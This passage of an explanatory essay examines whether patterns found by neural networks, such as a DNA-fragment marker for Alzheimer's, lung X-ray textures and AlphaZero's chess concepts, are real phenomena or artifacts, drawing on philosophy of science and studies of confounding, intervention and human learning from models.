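The laboratory's equipment also matters. When Markus and colleagues extracted DNA from the same pool of plasma with seven commercial kits, the measured fragment sizes varied significantly between kits.

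Careful handling seems to keep overall fragment lengths fairly stable. Markus and colleagues found no significant difference between three collection methods in 23 volunteers. *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation* (van der Pol, Moldovan and colleagues, 2021) found none between blood processed within four hours and blood processed later. But with samples this small, a modest difference could easily go unnoticed.

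To guard against such effects, Goodfire replaced each person's measurements with their ranks across the regions. Ranking removes a change that affects the whole genome equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others. Suppose the average fragment lengths in three regions are 158, 163 and 169 base pairs, which have ranks 1, 2 and 3. If poor storage shortens every fragment by 4 base pairs, the averages become 154, 159 and 165, and the ranks stay the same. But if something lengthens only the fragments in the first region, by 8 base pairs, the averages become 166, 163 and 169, and the first two regions swap ranks.

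van der Pol and colleagues found a difference of the second kind. They compared the balance of short and long fragments across the genome in healthy people from two clinical centres. The samples grouped by centre, whichever type of tube staff had used and even though all the samples went through the same processing procedure. There were only ten healthy people in this comparison, and the two centres had different volunteers, so the cause may lie in the people. But it shows that overall length can look normal while the pattern across regions reveals where a sample came from.

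Blood handling could explain Goodfire's result only if it differed between patients and controls in the same way in both studies. This makes handling a less likely explanation, but still a possible one. For instance, in both studies, patients might have given blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers at a research centre with a laboratory nearby.

Age is another possible confounder. Goodfire matched patients and controls for age in the training group, but says only that the test group was a different age. Van der Pol and colleagues found that fragment length did not vary significantly with age, but their subjects were 26 to 64 years old, with a median age of 34, so the finding is weak evidence about people in their seventies.

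### Other diseases that change the fragments

A real biological signal might still not be a signal of Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers ran into this problem by chance. *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients* (Curtis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that was looking for hidden cancers in people with unexplained blood clots. Many of the patients had a pattern of fragments that researchers had taken as a sign of cancer, but few of them had cancer.

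The team then sequenced 941 blood samples from 882 people. The fragment patterns of patients with clots, lupus and two other autoimmune diseases closely resembled those of patients with advanced cancer. The ratio of short to long fragments was higher in these patients than in cancer patients whose blood contained little tumour DNA. The patterns also correlated with levels of proteins that indicate inflammation, and Curtis and colleagues think inflammation is probably the common cause. Ordinary cancer classifiers trained only to distinguish cancer patients from healthy people therefore produce many false positives in people with these other diseases.

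Goodfire's classifier also learned by comparing patients with people who didn't have the disease. If people with Alzheimer's tend to have more inflammation than the controls, the classifier could be detecting the inflammation. The Parkinson's result makes a very general signal of illness less likely, but it doesn't rule out a signal from clots, infections or autoimmune disease. Liver problems are worth checking too. The trade magazine CLP reports a study that compared fragment patterns in 1,154 healthy people against 65 clinical variables and identified liver enzymes among the possible confounders.

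Curtis and colleagues improved their test by including patients with the other diseases from the start and adding protein measurements. Researchers studying Alzheimer's could do the same.

### Have larger studies reported?

Goodfire wrote in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a Goodfire page for prospective customers, says that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow. Neither company appears to have published that validation by early December 2026. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper about Pleiades, mentions several uses for cell-free DNA but gives no Alzheimer's result.

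A larger study called SANDBOX has begun. Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* describes it as a three-year British study that will try out blood markers, online tests of thinking and AI in memory clinics. At least one site was still being set up when it was due to start in September 2026, according to NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX*. The study covers "epigenetic markers" in general, so it may not test the eleven length measurements separately. It is also not independent of the company, because its chief investigator is Prima Mente's head of clinical translation, according to MediWales.

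Both companies stand to gain if the marker works, and Goodfire also gains if people believe that its tools can discover markers. These interests don't justify rejecting the result, and the study is open about its limits, but they are a reason to want another group to repeat the test, especially as some accounts already omit the caveats. The trade publication GEN writes that Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can serve as a new class of biomarkers. It also reports that the model has an 89 per cent success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but that figure measures the full model's performance, not that of fragment length on its own.

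A good confirmation study would fix the eleven measurements and their weights in advance, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the new patients. It would record the tube, the delay and the extraction kit for every sample, and include people with other diseases. It would also compare the classifier with existing blood tests. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) notes that the FDA had cleared no such tests before May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026. The first measures the ratio of two proteins, p-tau217 and a form of beta-amyloid, to assess whether the brain contains the plaques typical of the disease. A new marker that only repeated what these tests already show would have little use in a clinic, even if it were real.

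### Changing the phenomenon

All the evidence so far comes from observing people as they are. A stronger method is *intervention*, in which researchers deliberately change one thing and see what else changes. Buckner proposes using intervention to decide whether a pattern is an artifact, at least when a science aims to control what it studies. The idea goes back to a principle in Plato's *Sophist*, often paraphrased as "to be is to have causal power".

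Buckner gives a personal example. While living in Germany, Buckner often cycled through a forest where bright sunlight flickering between the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering arc that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had no such auras anywhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted being in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest. Medication or extra magnesium might prevent the aura without changing anything about the trees.

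For Buckner, a feature passes the test if changing it gives control over the phenomenon. Networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on complicated patterns, spread along the whole molecule, that people can't interpret. If scientists could use a network to work out how to alter such a pattern, and the protein then folded as they intended, the pattern could hardly be a mere artifact. Even colour can pass, although philosophers have often treated it as something the mind adds. A surface's colour affects how much of the sun's heat it absorbs, so climate models have to include it.

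Passing Buckner's test is strong evidence that a pattern is real, but failing it is only weak evidence that the pattern is an artifact, because many good signs of a phenomenon have no influence on it. For example, cooling a feverish patient with a wet towel doesn't cure the infection, but that doesn't make the fever an artifact. The aura also fails the test, so something else must distinguish it from the fever.

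Researchers need to alter the phenomenon while measuring it in the same way, and also alter the way of measuring while leaving the phenomenon alone. Changing only the phenomenon isn't enough. Curing an infection ends a fever, but felling the trees in a forest would also end the migraine auras a cyclist gets when riding through it. Changing the observer separates the two cases. A second doctor with a different thermometer would still find the fever, but a companion who doesn't get migraines could cycle through the same forest and see no aura, and a camera wouldn't record one.

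For fragment length in Alzheimer's, the simplest possibilities would give these results:

| What researchers change | If length is an effect of the disease | If length helps to cause the disease | If length reflects only blood handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the disease with a drug | Lengths move towards normal | Depends on where the drug acts | No change in lengths |
| Alter the fragments in patients' blood | Disease stays the same | Disease changes | Disease stays the same |
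| Split one blood sample and handle the halves differently | Lengths match | Lengths match | Lengths differ |

The last experiment is cheap and needs no treatment. A nurse draws two tubes from the same person at the same time, and the laboratory handles one as it handled the patients' samples and the other as it handled the controls'. Any difference in the classifier's score must then come from the handling or from random error. Handling will probably have some effect, so its size matters. A shift of a tenth of the usual gap between patients and controls can't explain the result, but if the shift is as large as the whole gap, the supposed marker is probably an artifact.

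The first experiment also has a weakness, because a drug might alter the fragments directly. Researchers would need to check whether fragment lengths change most in the patients whose disease slows most, and whether a second drug that works differently has the same effect.

### Markers that are not causes

To diagnose a disease, a doctor needs a reliable sign of it, but the sign doesn't have to cause the disease. Alzheimer Europe's *Results presented at AAIC 2026* (2026) describes research in which higher levels of p-tau217 in the blood predicted faster mental decline in older people who had no symptoms yet. The test would be just as useful for prediction even if removing the protein from the blood did nothing to slow the decline.

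The requirement is stricter for developing a treatment. Goodfire's customer page says that the biomarkers might help identify drug targets as well as diagnose disease. The 25-person test has some bearing on diagnosis but almost none on drug targets, because the short fragments may be debris from cells that have already died, in which case removing them wouldn't revive those cells or protect others.

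Some sciences can't intervene on what they study. Astronomers can't alter a distant star, and researchers can't ethically give healthy people Alzheimer's to study its effects on the blood. Buckner accepts that requiring causal control might be too strict, and that some sciences may have to rely on construct validity instead, by showing that a pattern holds across many different situations.

As a partial substitute, researchers could take blood from the same healthy people every year and wait for some of them to develop the disease. If the fragment lengths shift in those people before diagnosis and stay the same in the others, fixed differences between people can't be the reason. Neither can blood handling, as long as the laboratory treats everyone's samples alike. The reason could still be something else that changes as the disease approaches, such as a new medicine or weight loss. GEN reports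 that Prima Mente is conducting long-term studies that include both blood and brain tissue, which might also let researchers compare the fragments with the damage in the brain.

### A hypothesis taken to the laboratory

Researchers can intervene more freely on bacteria. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues followed a pattern in a model's predictions through to experiments on animals.

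1. They tested 39,312 chemical compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection, and which were toxic to human cells.
2. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds.
3. For compounds with promising predictions, they looked for the part of the molecule responsible for the high score. A search program trimmed away atoms and bonds and had the network score what was left, until it found a small part that still scored highly. They called this part the *rationale*.
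4. They grouped compounds that shared a rationale into possible new classes of antibiotic.
5. They tested 283 compounds on real bacteria.

Up to the fourth step, a rationale was only a statement about the network. It could have reflected a quirk of the first collection of compounds or of the way the network reads molecules. The fifth step tested the rationale as a claim about chemistry. The compounds that worked were concentrated in the classes that the rationales had picked out. One class acted against strains that resist common antibiotics, including MRSA, and the bacteria did not readily develop resistance to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with skin or thigh infections.

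This evidence differs in kind from an AUC on 25 people because the experimenters decide which dishes or mice receive the compound. If they treat the groups alike in every other way, scanner, clinic or storage time can't link the treatment to the outcome. If the bacteria then die in the treated dishes and grow in the untreated ones, the compound killed them, regardless of why the network gave it a high score.

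The experiments support the claim about the compounds more strongly than the claim about the rationale. To show that the shared part of the molecule is responsible for the antibacterial effect, chemists would have to compare molecules that differ in that part and in as little else as possible. If the effect disappears when they remove the part and returns when they put it back, the rationale has identified a part that contributes to the effect. Otherwise, the part may only mark a family of molecules that share some other property, such as the ability to get into the cell. The drug would work just as well in that case, but chemists couldn't rely on the part when designing new drugs.

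## Deciding what to do with a regularity that matches no human concept

Goodfire could test its pattern outside the network because people already know how to measure the length of a DNA fragment. Some patterns don't match anything people know how to measure. Suppose the texture at the edge of the lung predicts pneumonia at new hospitals and on other machines, fades as patients recover, and also appears on CT scans. Suppose too that radiologists can't see it in an X-ray or say what it consists of, even after studying hundreds of examples. The hospital has good reason to believe the texture is a sign of the disease, but it must still decide whether doctors should rely on a sign none of them can recognise.

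The doctors could use the texture as an instrument, acting on the classifier's score without understanding what explains it. Medicine has often worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model used this way to an oracle. Its predictions come without reasons, so people need outside grounds for believing them, such as the model's record or knowledge of its training. But a record covers only past conditions. If the hospital changes its machines or starts treating different patients, nobody can work out in advance whether the texture will still be reliable, so staff have to keep comparing the scores with confirmed diagnoses.

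Radiologists could instead try to learn the concept. A radiologist who can recognise the texture can notice when it is misleading, combine it with what the patient says, and look for it without the network. But learning takes time and may fail, and a radiologist might learn to see something that only resembles the texture.

Finally, engineers could train the network not to use the pattern. People can then check more of the features the network relies on, and artifacts are less likely to go unnoticed. The drawback is lower accuracy. On the tissue slides described earlier, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on ordinary images, although it raised accuracy on corrupted ones. Excluding whatever people can't recognise will also remove some real signs of disease.

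Ilyas and colleagues give a reason to exclude such patterns. They argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. If a classifier recognises a cat partly by its ears and partly by a faint pattern in the pixels, an explanation that mentions only the ears is incomplete, and one that includes the pixel pattern means little to a person. They conclude that researchers who want understandable models have to influence what the models learn during training. The argument is sound if the set of human concepts is fixed, but people can learn new ones.

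Buckner suggests sorting these features first, rather than dismissing them all or trusting them blindly. Some are what Goh called ensembles, which add up many weak signs. Buckner thinks a mature science might keep these, and that we might call one a "texture" if we could recognise it. Others are what Goh called containments, which mix a robust sign with useless noise, so scientists lose nothing by using the robust sign alone.

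### Concepts and stand-ins for concepts

Whether people can learn a network's concept depends partly on whether the network has one. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes two abilities that go with having a concept. One is recognising what the concept applies to, as when someone identifies both the Munich and the London underground railways as metros, and the other is using it, as when a child who has learned addition solves new sums. Both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child might add positive numbers correctly but fail with negative ones.

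Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and people have probably lost many hunting concepts that their ancestors had.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Part of the evidence for human concepts is that what a network learns on one task often helps it with another. Adversarial examples are part of the evidence against them. Freiesleben mainly disputes the further claim that individual units in a network store these concepts. Units that researchers have named after a concept often respond to it only weakly and don't play the role that concept should play in the network's predictions. So failing to find a "pneumonia unit" would not show that a network lacks the concept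 of pneumonia, which it might store across many units.

By contrast, the philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2023, according to Freiesleben, that networks develop *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts. A proxy functions like a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. For example, a doctor's concept of pneumonia is linked to infection, breathing and antibiotics. A network could sort X-rays as well as the doctor without any of those links, but then it wouldn't help decide which drug to prescribe.

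Boge still allows that scientists could learn from networks and, like Buckner, thinks networks may develop proxies for meaningful scientific concepts that people have not learned. Boge also disagrees with Freiesleben less than it first seems, because within a limited range, a proxy can provide both of the abilities Freiesleben describes. Researchers have to supply the links that a proxy lacks, as Goodfire tries to do by explaining why fragment lengths might change when cells die.

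### Realists and instrumentalists

*Scientific realists* think that successful theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. *Instrumentalists* treat theories as tools for prediction, and think a theory's success is reason to believe only that it works. A realist would take the X-ray classifier's success as evidence of a real feature of diseased lungs, while an instrumentalist would conclude only that the classifier sorts X-rays well.

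Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, suggest that machine learning might bring about "the triumph of anti-realism over realism". Networks predict successfully without an account of what exists, which makes it seem that science could do without one. But most philosophers who study scientific models have held that we can learn about a thing from a model only if the model represents it. Whether deep networks represent their targets is now debated, as *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) explains.

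The dispute affects what researchers do next. If the classifier's success is evidence of a real feature of the lung, it may be worth paying pathologists to look for that feature in tissue samples. If its success shows only that the classifier works, the hospital can still use it, but the pathologists have no more reason to look than before.

### Would success be a miracle?

The best-known argument for realism comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, discuss a version for neural networks by Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel. It says that a network *quasi-represents* its target if its internal workings correspond to the target in the way a representation would, even though they are not "about" the target as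 a sentence is about its subject. The argument then runs:

1. A network that quasi-represents its target is likely to succeed.
2. A network that doesn't is unlikely to succeed.
3. So a successful network probably quasi-represents its target.

The conclusion also depends on how common such networks are. Suppose networks that quasi-represent their targets succeed 90 per cent of the time and other networks 10 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the networks in a field quasi-represent their targets, the probability that a successful network does so is 32 per cent. If half of them do, the probability is 90 per cent. The field's overall success rate would be 14 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, so we can use it to tell the two cases apart. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel therefore take this rate into account.

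Predictive artifacts undermine the second premise. A network that relies on the mark in the corner of an X-ray will also do well on held-out images from the same hospitals. If such networks pass that test 80 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, a pass raises the probability of quasi-representation from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. The network that predicted beer-drinking from knee X-rays did better than chance, and its success can be explained without a miracle or a "beer feature" in the knee.

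Training keeps whatever works, which explains why engineers end up with successful networks but not what makes a particular network successful. An instrumentalist therefore can't use this selection to show that success never needs a realist explanation. Similarly, an airline that hires only people who pass an eye test will have pilots who see well, but each pilot sees well because of the state of their eyes. If a pattern keeps working at a hospital that supplied no training images, something must connect it to the disease there too. The realist is right that lasting success needs a lasting cause, but that cause might be a habit the two hospitals share rather than something in the lungs.

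Pizzochero and Ratti therefore consider whether a model still succeeds when conditions change. They trained a network on slides from one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Its AUC was 0.98 on other slides from that hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 image patches from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. Peculiarities of the training hospital can't explain the 0.94, but an artifact common to both hospitals still could, since both used the same two dyes.

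They nevertheless deny that this result gives realists what they want. Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* facts it was built to fit and *predicts* facts it was not. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a network succeeds on new images because they contain patterns that training had already selected it to recognise, so most of its successes are closer to accommodation. To measure this, they take the network's internal activity $z(x)$ for an image $x$, scaled to length 1, and calculate its average distance from the $k$ most similar training images:

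$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z(x) - z(x_j) \rVert.$$

A score of 0 means the network responds to the image exactly as it did to training images, and a score of 1 means the responses have nothing in common. With ten neighbours, the median score at the other hospital was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The network was also less confident about its correct answers when the score was high.

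The score is useful to people who treat a network as an instrument, because it gives a warning when an image is unfamiliar. It does less damage to realism, because a real sign of cancer should recur at another hospital, and calling the network's success there "accommodation" doesn't make an artifact any more likely to have survived the change. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves accept that correct answers at the other hospital are evidence that the network relies on something more than the methods of a single hospital.

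### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The chain could fold in so many ways that scientists long wondered how it settles into one shape so quickly. Their energy-based models had limited success in predicting that shape. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, then won the field's main prediction contest on its first attempt.

In 2020 Buckner conjectured that such networks succeed by detecting complex "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole chain. People might be unable to understand these fingerprints, just as they can't see the non-robust features in photographs. If so, the sensitivity that makes image classifiers easy to fool might also make networks good at predicting how proteins fold. The study Buckner cited in support, by Gainza and colleagues, concerns patterns on the surfaces of proteins, which are relevant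 to how proteins interact once they have folded.

The design of AlphaFold 2, the next version, suggests a less mysterious source for much of the success. The network receives the protein's own chain and the chains of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. If positions 12 and 95 change together in many species, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein, even though they are far apart on the chain.

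This clue depends on distant parts of the chain, as Buckner supposed, but biologists understood and used it before AlphaFold existed. The network can also draw on the known shapes of similar proteins, and its design builds in some geometry. Nobody can yet fully express how the trained network combines all this as principles a person could apply. We can therefore only partly understand why it succeeds, and the comparison with non-robust features remains a conjecture.

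Pizzochero and Ratti studied how much a related network, ESM-2, depends on familiar patterns. Meta trained ESM-2 on tens of millions of protein chains by hiding some of the amino acids and having it predict them. Pizzochero and Ratti hid 15 per cent of each chain in 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, at least five years after the training data. For the 5,583 hidden amino acids that ESM-2 predicted correctly, the median score $S$ was 0.17 with ten neighbours, so they conclude that the network relied mostly on patterns from its training.

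This is plausible because new entries in protein databases are often relatives of old ones, but the score is weak evidence for it. Comparing each protein with its nearest thousand neighbours, a tenth of the reference sample, raised the median only to 0.22. ESM-2 may respond similarly to most proteins, related or not. Its scores for wrong answers would help show whether 0.17 is low.

For many purposes, biologists don't have to decide whether the features a model uses correspond to anything real. The AlphaFold database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). A biologist who needs one of these structures can check it against a laboratory measurement of the same protein, whatever features AlphaFold used to predict it.

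### Guessing what a machine sees

A pattern can be unintelligible because people can't perceive it, define it or explain it. Nobody can see the average of 400 noisy pixels at a glance, but its definition takes one line. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't define it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. For decades, people could recognise and define aspirin without knowing why it worked. A measuring device solves the first problem, practice may help with the second, and the third requires research into causes.

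People can also partly recognise patterns that seem meaningless. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used images that look like abstract shapes or television static but that a network labels as familiar objects. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images and guessed which of two labels, such as "bagel" or "pinwheel", the network had given each one. They chose the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When other participants chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of them did better than chance.

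The last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that someone could count as better than chance by matching the network on only 2 of the 48 images. On average, people matched it about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on as many as half the images.

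Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong answers more tempting. For a picture of a fluorescent orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. When people chose among four such labels for each of ten images, they agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives, agreement was 49.8 per cent. People had apparently noticed colours and shapes that narrowed down the options, but not whatever made the network more than 99 per cent confident in one label out of a thousand.

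These images also differ from ordinary photographs that contain faint patterns, because an algorithm generated them purely to fool a network. Zhou and Firestone's closest test of faint patterns used handwritten digits that a network misread after a few pixels were altered. People had to pick the wrong digit that the network had output. They were right 16 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. So people can make only slight use of such patterns, at least without training.

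### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
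2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction in its internal activity along which the chosen line scored at least as high at every step, using as few of the network's numbers as possible. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
3. They used example positions to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for it. Their criteria at this step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
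4. They dropped another 27.1 per cent of those left, because patterns found in human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

The four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied those puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

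| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. The total number of correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. One concept involved restricting the opponent while gaining space. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn from in front of its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of the four new ones later. For another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before studying but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

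The improvement suggests that the players learned something, but perhaps not the concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have picked up AlphaZero's general habits, such as caring less about losing pieces. Schut and colleagues tested the second possibility on an earlier version of AlphaZero, and it learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Showing random positions to a comparison group of grandmasters would test the same possibility in people.

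Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can, in principle, understand anything a network learns that works on new cases. The chess study gives this some support, but fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both filters, so it provides little evidence about the rest. Learning is also unusually easy in chess, because the player sees the whole position and AlphaZero can show why a move is good by playing out what follows. A radiologist learning to see the texture in the lung would have only labelled examples. Even so, if a few radiologists learned to spot the texture and could point it out to one another, it would become a human concept by Freiesleben's definition.

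### Matching the choice to the use

Suppose the hospital uses the classifier only to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. Every patient still gets a doctor's opinion, and a mistake causes a delay of a few hours. Then it's reasonable to use the texture without understanding it. Even if the texture is an artifact, it could still help order the X-rays as long as its cause doesn't change. The hospital would need to keep checking the scores against diagnoses, and could use a measure like Pizzochero and Ratti's to flag images unlike those in the training set.

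A scientist who wants to explain pneumonia needs more than a reliable score, so has a stronger reason to try to learn the concept. They may not need to learn all of it. Buckner notes that ease of understanding is only one quality of a good explanation. Others include precision, factual accuracy and fit with background theory, and a pattern that nobody can picture might do well on all of these. For example, physicists use quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds, although they can't picture the electron it describes.

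The case for excluding the texture is strongest when someone has to justify a decision to the person it affects. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's treatment because the classifier gave a low score. The insurer can cite the classifier's record as a reason for using it in general. But if nobody can say what the texture is, the patient can't check whether it is absent or argue that this case is an exception.

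Excluding the texture would also harm some patients, because a less accurate classifier will miss more disease. One compromise is to use the texture to select patients for a further test, such as a CT scan, and to base the decision on results that the doctor and patient can discuss. Patients with low scores would not be selected, so the hospital should also scan a random sample of them to estimate how many cases the classifier misses.
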